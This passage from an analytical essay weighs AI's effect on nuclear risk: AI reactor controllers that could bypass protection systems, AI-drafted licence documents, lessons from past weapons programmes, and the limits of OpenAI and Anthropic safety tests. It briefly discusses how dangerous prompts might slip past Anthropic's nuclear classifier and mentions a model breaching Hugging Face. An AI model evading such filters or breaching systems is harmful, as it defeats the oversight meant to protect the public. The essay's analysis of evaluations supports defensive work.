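yearly chance of an unchecked fault = 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

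Now assume that 1 per cent of control faults also disable the protection system, and that it works as before in the other 99 per cent:

yearly chance = 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

Under these assumptions, a connection that matters in only one fault in a hundred makes the danger a hundred times greater. The next table shows the result under different ones.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of an unchecked fault |
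|---|---|
| One fault in ten years, independent protection | 1 in 100,000 |
| One fault every year, independent protection | 1 in 10,000 |
| One fault in ten years, 1% also disable protection | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with protection otherwise ten times more reliable | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One fault in twenty years, 1% also disable protection | about 1 in 2,000 |
| One fault in ten years, 0.01% also disable protection | about 1 in 50,000 |

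An AI controller that never affected the protection system would be safer than one that had a tenth as many faults but disabled the protection system 1 per cent of the time. If the controller can disable the protection system, improving the protection equipment hardly helps, because nearly all the danger comes from faults that bypass it.

If each of 94 reactors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unchecked fault each year, there would be one such fault about every 1,000 years. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be one about every 11 years. A fault would not necessarily cause a release, because operators, emergency cooling and containment could still prevent it. The calculation also treats the reactors separately, but if many plants used the same AI product, one error in an update could affect them all in the same week.

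AI could create such a connection even with no wire between it and the protection system. For example, if a maintenance model wrongly classified a faulty sensor as healthy, and both the controller and the protection system relied on that sensor, the controller could make a mistake that the protection system failed to detect. An attacker might also try to corrupt both systems. An AI might also help engineers calculate the limits at which the protection system acts, and if those limits were wrong, the equipment could work perfectly and still shut the reactor down too late.

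Shared failures also happen in reactors without AI. The operators at Chernobyl had disabled some of the protective systems for a test, and the tsunami at Fukushima flooded backup equipment. Engineers therefore have long experience of looking for such failures, but a learned system makes the search harder because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail.

### AI in preparing licence documents

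A company that wants to build or run a reactor must show a regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that it understands the plant's risks and can control them. The written safety analysis describes possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them, so an error in it could affect both the design of the controls and the protection meant to catch their faults.

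The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool called Gordian, from the company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of a licence application in one day, work that would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. The department describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Speed matters to the industry because the government now allows at most 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*.

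The expert who reviewed the result judged it comparable to a "Revision 0" document, or first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The output was incomplete because the source documents were, though the tool identified some of the missing and inconsistent information. A department spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. A plant should normally run within the operating range and must never pass a safety limit, so confusing the two in a final document could undermine the protection system's settings.

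Guerra and Khlaaf, whose report the AI Now Institute published before this trial, object to the whole approach. They argue that the purpose of the paperwork is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks. An engineer who has to explain why a cooling system will work may discover that it won't. If a model writes the explanation, the engineer may never work through the reasoning. They also expect language models to produce convincing text with subtle errors that reviewers will miss because of automation bias. They cite researchers at NASA, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments and warned that automation might "set the human up to fail".

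Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence about accuracy is less persuasive. They compare models' scores of under 50 per cent on a test of factual questions with reliability rates of 95 to 99 per cent for nuclear systems. These measure different things, and the models tested were old by 2026. The test also measured what models could answer unaided, whereas Gordian works from supplied documents and cites them. Guerra and Khlaaf suggest that careful review might take longer than writing without AI, but the study they cite is of experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025.

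The argument about understanding does not depend on those figures, and it would apply even to a model that made very few mistakes.

People who use these tools answer that an expert remains responsible. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets him "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and the expert then has to examine the result. He said faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said it was using AI to check its plans and designs and to help with permits for its plant in Wyoming.

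Managers and deadlines, as well as the software, affect whether the time saved goes into better safety work. The department compared a day of AI drafting with weeks of human drafting, which leaves out the time needed for a thorough review. AI could improve a safety analysis if companies used the saved weeks for independent calculations, but Guerra and Khlaaf's worry would be justified if companies used them to submit the application sooner.

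The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in that process. A ban would remove the risk from AI-written arguments, but it would also prevent engineers from using AI to look for gaps in arguments people wrote. A narrower rule could require engineers to write the central safety argument themselves but allow them to use AI to check it for errors. Engineers would keep most of the understanding they gain from writing the argument, though they would save much less time than if AI wrote it.

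Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that licensing tools could expose sensitive nuclear information and so help states seeking weapons. The Gordian trial used openly available documents, but the next phase would use approved safety documents from willing participants and would need a secure computing environment.

### How the harm compares with nuclear war

A reactor accident can be terrible without approaching the scale of nuclear war. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and forced several hundred thousand people to leave their homes. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima, small by modern standards, killed perhaps 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

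Accidents also tend to leave more time for a response. People can often evacuate or shelter while engineers try to restore cooling, and an accident at one plant does not give another country a reason to retaliate. But governments may allow AI to run small reactors long before they consider letting it launch missiles, so harm from reactors could come sooner.

If reactor accidents killed 10,000 people once every ten years, which is far worse than the record so far, they would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If each year brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, the average would be 100,000 deaths a year. With these rough figures, an AI that doubled the danger from reactors would add as many expected deaths as one that raised the chance of nuclear war by 1% of its present level.

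## Was knowledge or material the obstacle in past programmes?

Past weapons programmes give some support both to Stewart and to Allison and Herzog. Making the material was usually by far the largest job, but states often got stuck on it because they lacked skill and good management.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials in the early 1960s worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might be next to build nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether physicists could design a credible bomb without secret information. It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined later. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, in case someone gave away an answer through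 a facial expression.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three. They succeeded, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). James Frank, a weapons designer who edited their report, told them afterwards that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

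But nobody built the device. The physicists could assume that their imaginary country had plants to make the fissile material. In their report, they called making it the major expense and expected the plants to employ several hundred people. Frank said that all three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it.

In one respect, the experiment may make design look harder than it is. The physicists admitted they could have finished a different design much sooner, but they found theirs more interesting. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

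The National Security Archive puts the total effort at three person-years. A human-level AI might reduce that to weeks, or let less able physicists do the work. But three person-years is a tiny part of a programme that needs hundreds of people for its plants alone.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The costs of the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, give a rough idea of the proportions. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes its figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The figures cover spending through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

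| Site or item | Purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Mainly enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium and other raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
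| Heavy water plants | A backup for plutonium production | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, only a few thousand of them at Los Alamos. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that it was more an industrial effort than a scientific one. Wellerstein also argues that German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to industrial production.

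However, some of the money spent on material was spent because knowledge was missing. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants that used different methods, and Hanford took a fourth route, partly because nobody knew which would work. A state that starts today knows from the published history that several methods work, so it can choose one. Knowledge has therefore already made material cheaper without any help from AI.

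The shares in the table can show how much AI might save. If a fraction f of a programme's cost becomes s times cheaper, the cost that remains is:

remaining cost = (1 − f) + f/s

Computer engineers use the same formula, which they call Amdahl's law, to work out how much one faster part speeds up a whole machine. Suppose AI makes design ten times cheaper and does nothing else. Taking the 4 per cent spent at Los Alamos as f:

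remaining cost = 0.96 + 0.04/10 = 0.964

The state would save less than 4 per cent, and it would save only 4 per cent if design cost nothing at all.

Suppose AI also cuts the engineering cost of making the material. Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 83.5 per cent of the budget. Wellerstein divides the spending into plant and operations, but the accounts do not separate engineering from concrete, wages and electricity, so engineering's share has to be a guess. If it was a fifth of the cost of material, f rises to about 0.21, and if it was two-fifths, to about 0.37.

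| What AI makes cheaper | f | Remaining cost if four times cheaper | If ten times cheaper | If free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 0.04 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Design, and engineering at a fifth of material costs | 0.21 | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Design, and engineering at two-fifths of material costs | 0.37 | 72% | 67% | 63% |

A better AI adds little once the work it can do is already cheap. The saving depends much more on that work's share of the programme. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon designer will expect it to save a few per cent, while someone who thinks of it as a plant engineer might expect a fifth or a third.

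The Manhattan Project was also unusual because it worked in great haste and had to invent most of what it used. Later enrichment plants are smaller and use far less electricity, so material probably takes a smaller share of a modern programme's budget. That share would have to fall a great deal before design became the main expense.

### Why cost is not time

A step that accounts for little of a programme's cost can take up much of its time. Suppose a state spends three years building a plant and then five years getting it to run properly, and the second stage accounts for a tenth of the cost. An AI that halved the cost and length of the second stage would cut the programme's total cost by 5 per cent and its length by about 31 per cent.

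A lack of knowledge held up Iran's early work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use. Alisa Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) recounts that Iran had all the materials it needed, but many of the machines destroyed themselves and the engineers did not know why. The cause was a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts. It was easy to correct, but Iran lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work while searching for it.

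A human-level AI might have suggested the answer on the first day. But it would have needed a description of what the technicians were doing, and people rarely think to describe a habit that seems harmless. An experienced engineer in the room might have noticed the habit without being told.

Whether money or time is the limit also depends on the state. The United States in 1943 could pay for several methods at once to save time. A poor state may have to work slowly because it cannot afford to go faster, so lower costs could let it build a bomb sooner.

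### What documents could not teach

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, whatever written records remained.

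The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from past programmes. Physicists at first thought designing the bomb would be easy once they had the material, and Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

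The Soviet delay may have come from a shortage of plutonium rather than of skill. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to make plutonium in a country devastated by war. If the designers were ready before the plutonium was, any skills they had lacked did not delay the programme. The four years show that a description of a bomb is not enough to build one, but they don't show whether the remaining obstacle was skill or material.

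Livermore's early history separates the effects of knowledge and material more clearly. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and it didn't have to make its own material. Its first two nuclear tests failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Dennis attributes the failures largely to inexperience, although he notes that the designers were also trying to make something quite different from the Los Alamos weapons. A state content with a proven design would have an easier task.

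The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also had no weapons experience, but they succeeded, at least on paper. The two results are compatible if tacit knowledge matters more for manufacture and for advanced weapons than for a first design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did so to some extent.

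Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop it. He also notes that what counts as tacit changes over time. Copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", and now a machine does it. In a study of biological weapons, Revill and Jefferson similarly argue that information technology has partly eroded this barrier. AI could continue the trend, but no company sells a machine that automates the skilled work of making a bomb.

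The American weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. They may well have been right, though experts are rarely willing to say that a program could replace them. The simulations of the 1990s also only did calculations, whereas a human-level AI would be able to discuss a puzzling result with an engineer.

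New nuclear states have usually got their skills by training their own people. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but often sent their first generation of scientists abroad to learn. South Africa, for example, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Dennis mentions an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranian engineers, but the mass movement of Soviet experts to hostile states that Western governments feared in the 1990s never happened.

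This pattern suggests that AI could substitute for some of the teaching that scientists used to go abroad for. It would also help keep a programme secret. Carrigan wants governments to tell the IAEA more about who trains where, but that information would reveal less if people could learn more at home. However, scientists who went abroad also worked in laboratories beside people who knew the equipment, and an AI could describe that experience but not replace it.

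### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

Pakistan is perhaps the best example of how much one person's knowledge can matter. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor of URENCO, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. An AI trained on public documents could not have replaced him, because much of what he took was secret. It might have helped the engineers who turned his drawings into machines.

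In 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, if the news reports that Dennis relies on are correct. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. If he is right, Pakistan had both the material and the design but still lacked some of the skill it needed. But it is hard to know how fast Pakistan would have gone without the gift, and by then it had been training people and building its own plant for years.

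Khan later sold the technology, and Libya was his most ambitious customer. His network promised Libya a complete weapons complex, including centrifuges and the means to machine the material. When Libya gave up the programme in 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it, and thinks Libya would have kept depending on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

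Skill was therefore plainly scarce in Libya. An AI could have reduced the dependence on Khan by explaining the equipment, training staff and pointing out missing or faulty parts. It would not have given Libya experienced machinists and technicians, or managers who could get a plant running. American and British agencies had also penetrated Khan's network and intercepted a shipment on its way to Libya, which better engineering advice would not have prevented.

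Iraq had far more capable people. After Israel bombed its main research reactor in 1981, it spent most of a decade trying to enrich uranium in secret. It had money, thousands of staff and considerable success in buying foreign equipment, but by the 1991 Gulf War it had not made enough material for a single bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi say it needed time to learn to operate what it had bought and had not solved all the problems of weapon design.

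Iraq relied mainly on an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. According to Dennis, foreign intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's progress partly because they expected it to start from newer technology. The method was slow, and he thinks it would never have made Iraq a major producer of nuclear weapons.

Human-level AI could probably have saved more time in Iraq than in the other two programmes. Iraq's engineers could have put advice into practice, and they were stuck on problems with machines they already had. With AI, they might also have learned sooner which of their methods were going badly. But AI could not have supplied the parts Iraq failed to buy or made the regime more patient with its scientists.

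### How hard is enrichment for a determined state?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, argues that technology no longer holds most states back. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this partly on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and technical resources. He thinks governments rely too heavily on restricting supply.

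If Kemp is right, Stewart's premise is weaker than it sounds, because many states could make the material if they decided to. But AI would not add much in that case either, since those states could make the material without it.

Being able to build a centrifuge does not guarantee a successful weapons programme. Iran obtained centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, though politics as well as engineering caused delays. In *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans finds that at least half of the weapons projects that states launched since 1970 have definitely failed, and that most of the successful ones took much longer than expected.

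Hymans puts much of the blame on management. A Carnegie Endowment review of his book (2013) describes how he contrasts China with Yugoslavia. Mao Zedong gave the Chinese bomb a high priority, and Nie Rongzhen, who ran the work, was free to make good use of his scientists' professionalism and patriotism. China tested a device after about five years. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals after India's 1974 test to build a bomb, but they did not deliver one.

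This persuasively explains why similar resources produced such different results. The failure rate is harder to interpret, because a project can also end when allies pressure a government or its leaders lose interest. Hymans's *Botching the Bomb*, an essay from the same year, suggested in its subtitle that Iran's programme might also fail on its own. Iran went on to build a large enrichment capacity, so bad management does not reliably keep a state from making material.

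Kemp and Hymans can both be right if the technology is within reach but many governments run their programmes badly. Human-level AI could help a manager plan the work and notice delays, but it would be much less useful where the country's leader caused the problems.

### Aum Shinrikyo and non-state groups

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known non-state group to have sought a nuclear weapon. It was wealthy, recruited trained scientists and built contacts in Russia. Notes that police seized from a senior member mention the price of a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the group bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it showed an interest in mining uranium. As far as anyone knows, it never obtained fissile material.

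Aum Shinrikyo turned to biological and chemical weapons. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known casualties, and its plant for making the nerve agent sarin in bulk never worked as planned. But the cult still made enough sarin to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

An AI adviser might have made the group more dangerous in chemistry and biology, where it had or could get the ingredients and failed largely because of poor technique. Its nuclear effort never got far enough for bomb design to matter. An adviser could have explained that uranium from an Australian mine would be useless without an enrichment plant.

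Aum is only one group, and an erratic one, so its case cannot show what a better-organised group would do with stolen material. Lackner and Kara think such a group might build a crude device, citing a 2006 article by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier on how difficult it would be for terrorists to build one. Decades after the Nth Country Experiment, Selden, who took part in it, similarly thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. If they are right, AI could reduce the skill a group needs once it has the material.

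### What human-level AI could have changed

The table lists what human-level AI might have contributed to each programme. These are judgements about events that did not happen, and the entries for Iraq and Pakistan are the least certain.

| Case | Gap that AI could plausibly fill | Gap that it could not fill |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Most of the reading and calculation | Material, manufacture and testing |
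| Soviet Union after 1945 | Some of the engineering problems in copying the bomb | A plutonium industry |
| Pakistan | Training, and finding faults in centrifuges | Secret designs and willing suppliers |
| Libya | Explaining equipment and training staff | Experienced technicians, good managers and a secure supply |
| Iraq before 1991 | Comparing methods and getting machines to work | Missing parts and political interference |
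| Aum Shinrikyo | Realistic advice about what was feasible | Fissile material |

On this evidence, Stewart is right about groups like Aum and states with little industry. Allison and Herzog have a better case where a state has competent engineers and working factories but keeps failing to run its equipment. Few states that want a bomb fit that description, so AI might greatly help one or two programmes but make little difference to most.

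Even a modest time saving could have serious consequences in such a case. Estimates vary, but many put Iraq within a few years of a bomb in 1991. If AI had saved its engineers three years out of ten, Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait.

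## What tests of AI models on nuclear questions have shown

AI companies have published only a few results on whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most measure what a model knows or how well a filter detects dangerous conversations, rather than how much the model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon. The companies also have trouble checking their models' answers because much of the relevant information is classified.

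### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes in some detail three tests of the model on nuclear questions. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes when it releases the model. Much more capable models have since replaced o1, so its scores are out of date, but the tests still show what such methods can and cannot measure.

In the first test, nine nuclear and radiological specialists tried to find out whether o1 could help create a weapon. They held free-form conversations with a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Beforehand, OpenAI taught them its four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz.

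Of the 42 conversations they held, 32 ended with a low rating and 10 with a medium one. Four were first rated high, but further experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings. Finding no high final ratings in 42 conversations does not by itself rule out that up to about 7 per cent of similar conversations would deserve one.

The released version of o1 refused all the medium-risk and high-risk requests, and OpenAI rated it low risk for nuclear and radiological weapons. That rating applies to the model with its protections in place. Nearly a quarter of the conversations with the unprotected version were medium risk, so someone who got round the refusals might have received more help than the rating suggests.

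Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the other two tests, both sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to proliferation. OpenAI reports that o1 outperformed GPT-4o, an earlier model, by 20 per cent. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, calculations, or connections between fields. o1 scored 70 per cent on these, well above GPT-4o but about the same as the preview version of o1.

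A score of 70 per cent on 87 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, if one treats the questions as a sample of all those Hecla might have asked. A bigger problem is that only two of the nine topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are clearly about making a nuclear explosion. Most of the others are about dirty bombs, sources of radioactive material, or sabotage. A model could therefore score 70 per cent overall and still do badly on the two topics that matter most to a weapons programme.

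OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It said that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

### Why a quiz score is not uplift

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of the questions right on its own. Engineers who score 68 per cent with a search engine might score 72 per cent with the model, a gain of 4 points. Students might go from 30 to 65 per cent, a gain of 35 points. The model's own score is the same in both cases, so it does not show the size of the gain. OpenAI's card gives no human scores on the nuclear questions.

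Multiple-choice questions also give the model a short list of answers that includes the right one, and an engineer with a broken machine has no such list. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70 per cent on average.

How useful a model is also depends on who is using it, not only on its score. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row and could not check any of them, a model that was right 70 per cent of the time would get all ten right about 3 per cent of the time. A competent engineer would notice some of the mistakes and ask again, so a state programme could find the same model quite helpful even if it were nearly useless to a novice.

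OpenAI's biology tests show that a high quiz score need not mean practical ability. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, o1 beat the median human expert, who scored 57 per cent. OpenAI still judged that its models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. If OpenAI was right, a good score on nuclear questions is even weaker evidence that a model could help a novice build a bomb, because the novice would also need fissile material.

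Quiz scores are also poor evidence that a model is safe. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI released the preview version of o1 before finishing a hands-on laboratory test, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. The criticism is about biology, but a low nuclear score would have the same weakness, because a model might do badly on obscure facts and still be good at working out why equipment keeps failing.

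Tests can also understate what a model can do. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that many of the scores were too low to be credible and that OpenAI may not have tested the version it released. OpenAI described the tested model as "near-final" and called its results a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or weeks of use might reveal greater abilities.

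### How OpenAI changed its treatment of nuclear risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the most severe risks from its models. The first version, from 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, split up the CBRN category. Biological and chemical capabilities remained a tracked category, while nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "research category". OpenAI tests tracked capabilities before it releases a major model. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of them, the company promises not to release it until protections have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a research category, OpenAI promises to develop better tests and descriptions of the threat, and to share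 summaries where feasible, but it does not set a "high" level.

OpenAI gave reasons much like Ian Stewart's. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and a means of delivery. OpenAI added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It said it would keep training its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests, test those refusals, and consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

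If nuclear material is the obstacle, the danger from a model may be small. But if the necessary information is classified, OpenAI may be unable to tell how large the danger is, which is a reason for government testing but not for thinking the danger is low.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must have a plausible way of happening, the capability must be measurable, and the potential harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that the actor could not cause, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A nuclear explosion could be severe enough, but nuclear risk seems most likely to fail the measurement criterion, given what OpenAI says about classified information.

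The argument about fissile material also applies poorly to the radiological half of the category, since a dirty bomb needs none. A dirty bomb might well fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that would be a separate reason for not tracking it. OpenAI said it would prioritise nuclear risks because they are likely to be much more severe.

OpenAI's definition of the nuclear capability it will study includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That is close to the danger Allison and Herzog describe, in which a competent state uses AI to hide its work. But the physical barriers OpenAI lists would hinder terrorists much more than a state that already has an enrichment plant.

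### Did later revisions restore nuclear risk?

Later documents have not moved nuclear risk back to the tracked list. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers CBRN as a whole but repeats the 2025 reasons about nuclear weapons almost word for word. It divides CBRN capabilities into three tiers, and the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. A model that gave strong help with a nuclear weapon, but not with a biological or chemical one, would fit neither tier.

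The 2026 document also sets a much lower bar for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A dirty bomb that contaminated a city centre might cause $1 billion in damage without killing many people. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to set a radiological limit under this document than under the Preparedness Framework, but it has only promised further research.

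OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it said it was rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The immediate reasons were the cyber abilities of a new model, Astra, and another OpenAI model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI still assessed the model under the framework it had introduced in April 2025.

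Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This weakens one of the reasons from 2025, because classified information is less of a barrier if a model can help someone steal it. Bajema and Zarka feared this when they warned about digitised weapons data. Fissile material would still be as hard to get, but a company that tests nuclear knowledge and cyber skill separately could miss what a user might do by combining them.

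### Anthropic's work with the US government

The AI company Anthropic has got round part of the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. The work began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, a practice called "red teaming". Unlike most company staff, they could compare Claude's answers with classified information.

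Anthropic's testing was better informed than OpenAI's test of o1, but the public learns less from it because Anthropic did not disclose in its account how much help Claude gave. Claude may have done badly, or it may have done well enough to worry people, and the later decision to build a filter does not show which.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development. The list's security classification allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The aim, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), is to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

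Neither side could freely share its data, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. So Anthropic invented test prompts based on examples from the NNSA. It ran them through the filter, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the filter and repeated the process. It used 300 prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2025).

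In preliminary tests that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the filter was 96.2 per cent accurate overall. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

These figures measure how well the filter recognises a dangerous conversation, not how useful Claude's answers would have been to someone building a weapon.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well such a filter works because it depends on the mix of prompts. In Anthropic's test, the filter's only errors were missing 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts. These misses made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. With 300 prompts, that would mean roughly 220 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones, with about 11 of the harmful ones missed.

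The mix in real conversations is very different. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

A result of no false alarms in about 80 harmless prompts does not mean that the filter never raises them. Let p be the filter's true rate of false alarms and n the number of harmless prompts. The chance of seeing no false alarm is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

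(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to tests of different sizes.

| Harmless prompts, with no false alarms | Highest plausible rate of false alarms | False alarms per million harmless conversations, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
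| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If people held a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones, the filter would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. Anthropic's test cannot rule out that reviewers would have to find them among 37,500 false alarms, though the true number could be far lower. To show that false alarms would not outnumber harmful conversations, Anthropic would need to test the filter on about 30,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

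The rule also depends on the test prompts resembling real conversations, which they did not do very closely. Anthropic says its invented prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas real ones were more complex and surprising. In use, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly classified them as harmless.

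Missed cases are harder to count in practice, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the filter has let through. The filter missed 11 of 220 harmful prompts in testing, so its true miss rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be between 3 and 9 per cent. Even 9 per cent might be low enough to catch a user who asks many dangerous questions, since the filter would have many chances. But wording that gets past the filter once may get past it every time. A careful user would also try to make weapons work look like ordinary engineering, which clear-cut test prompts are least likely to cover.

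Anthropic reports that, in actual use, the filter caught deliberately dangerous prompts from some of its own staff, who were testing Claude without knowing that the filter was running. Like the invented prompts, though, these were meant to look dangerous.

At the time of the announcement, the filter monitored only part of Claude's traffic. If that part had been a random 10 per cent, even a perfectly accurate filter would have caught only about one in ten harmful conversations. The filter also does nothing about open-weight models. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

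### Can a model reveal secrets it never had?

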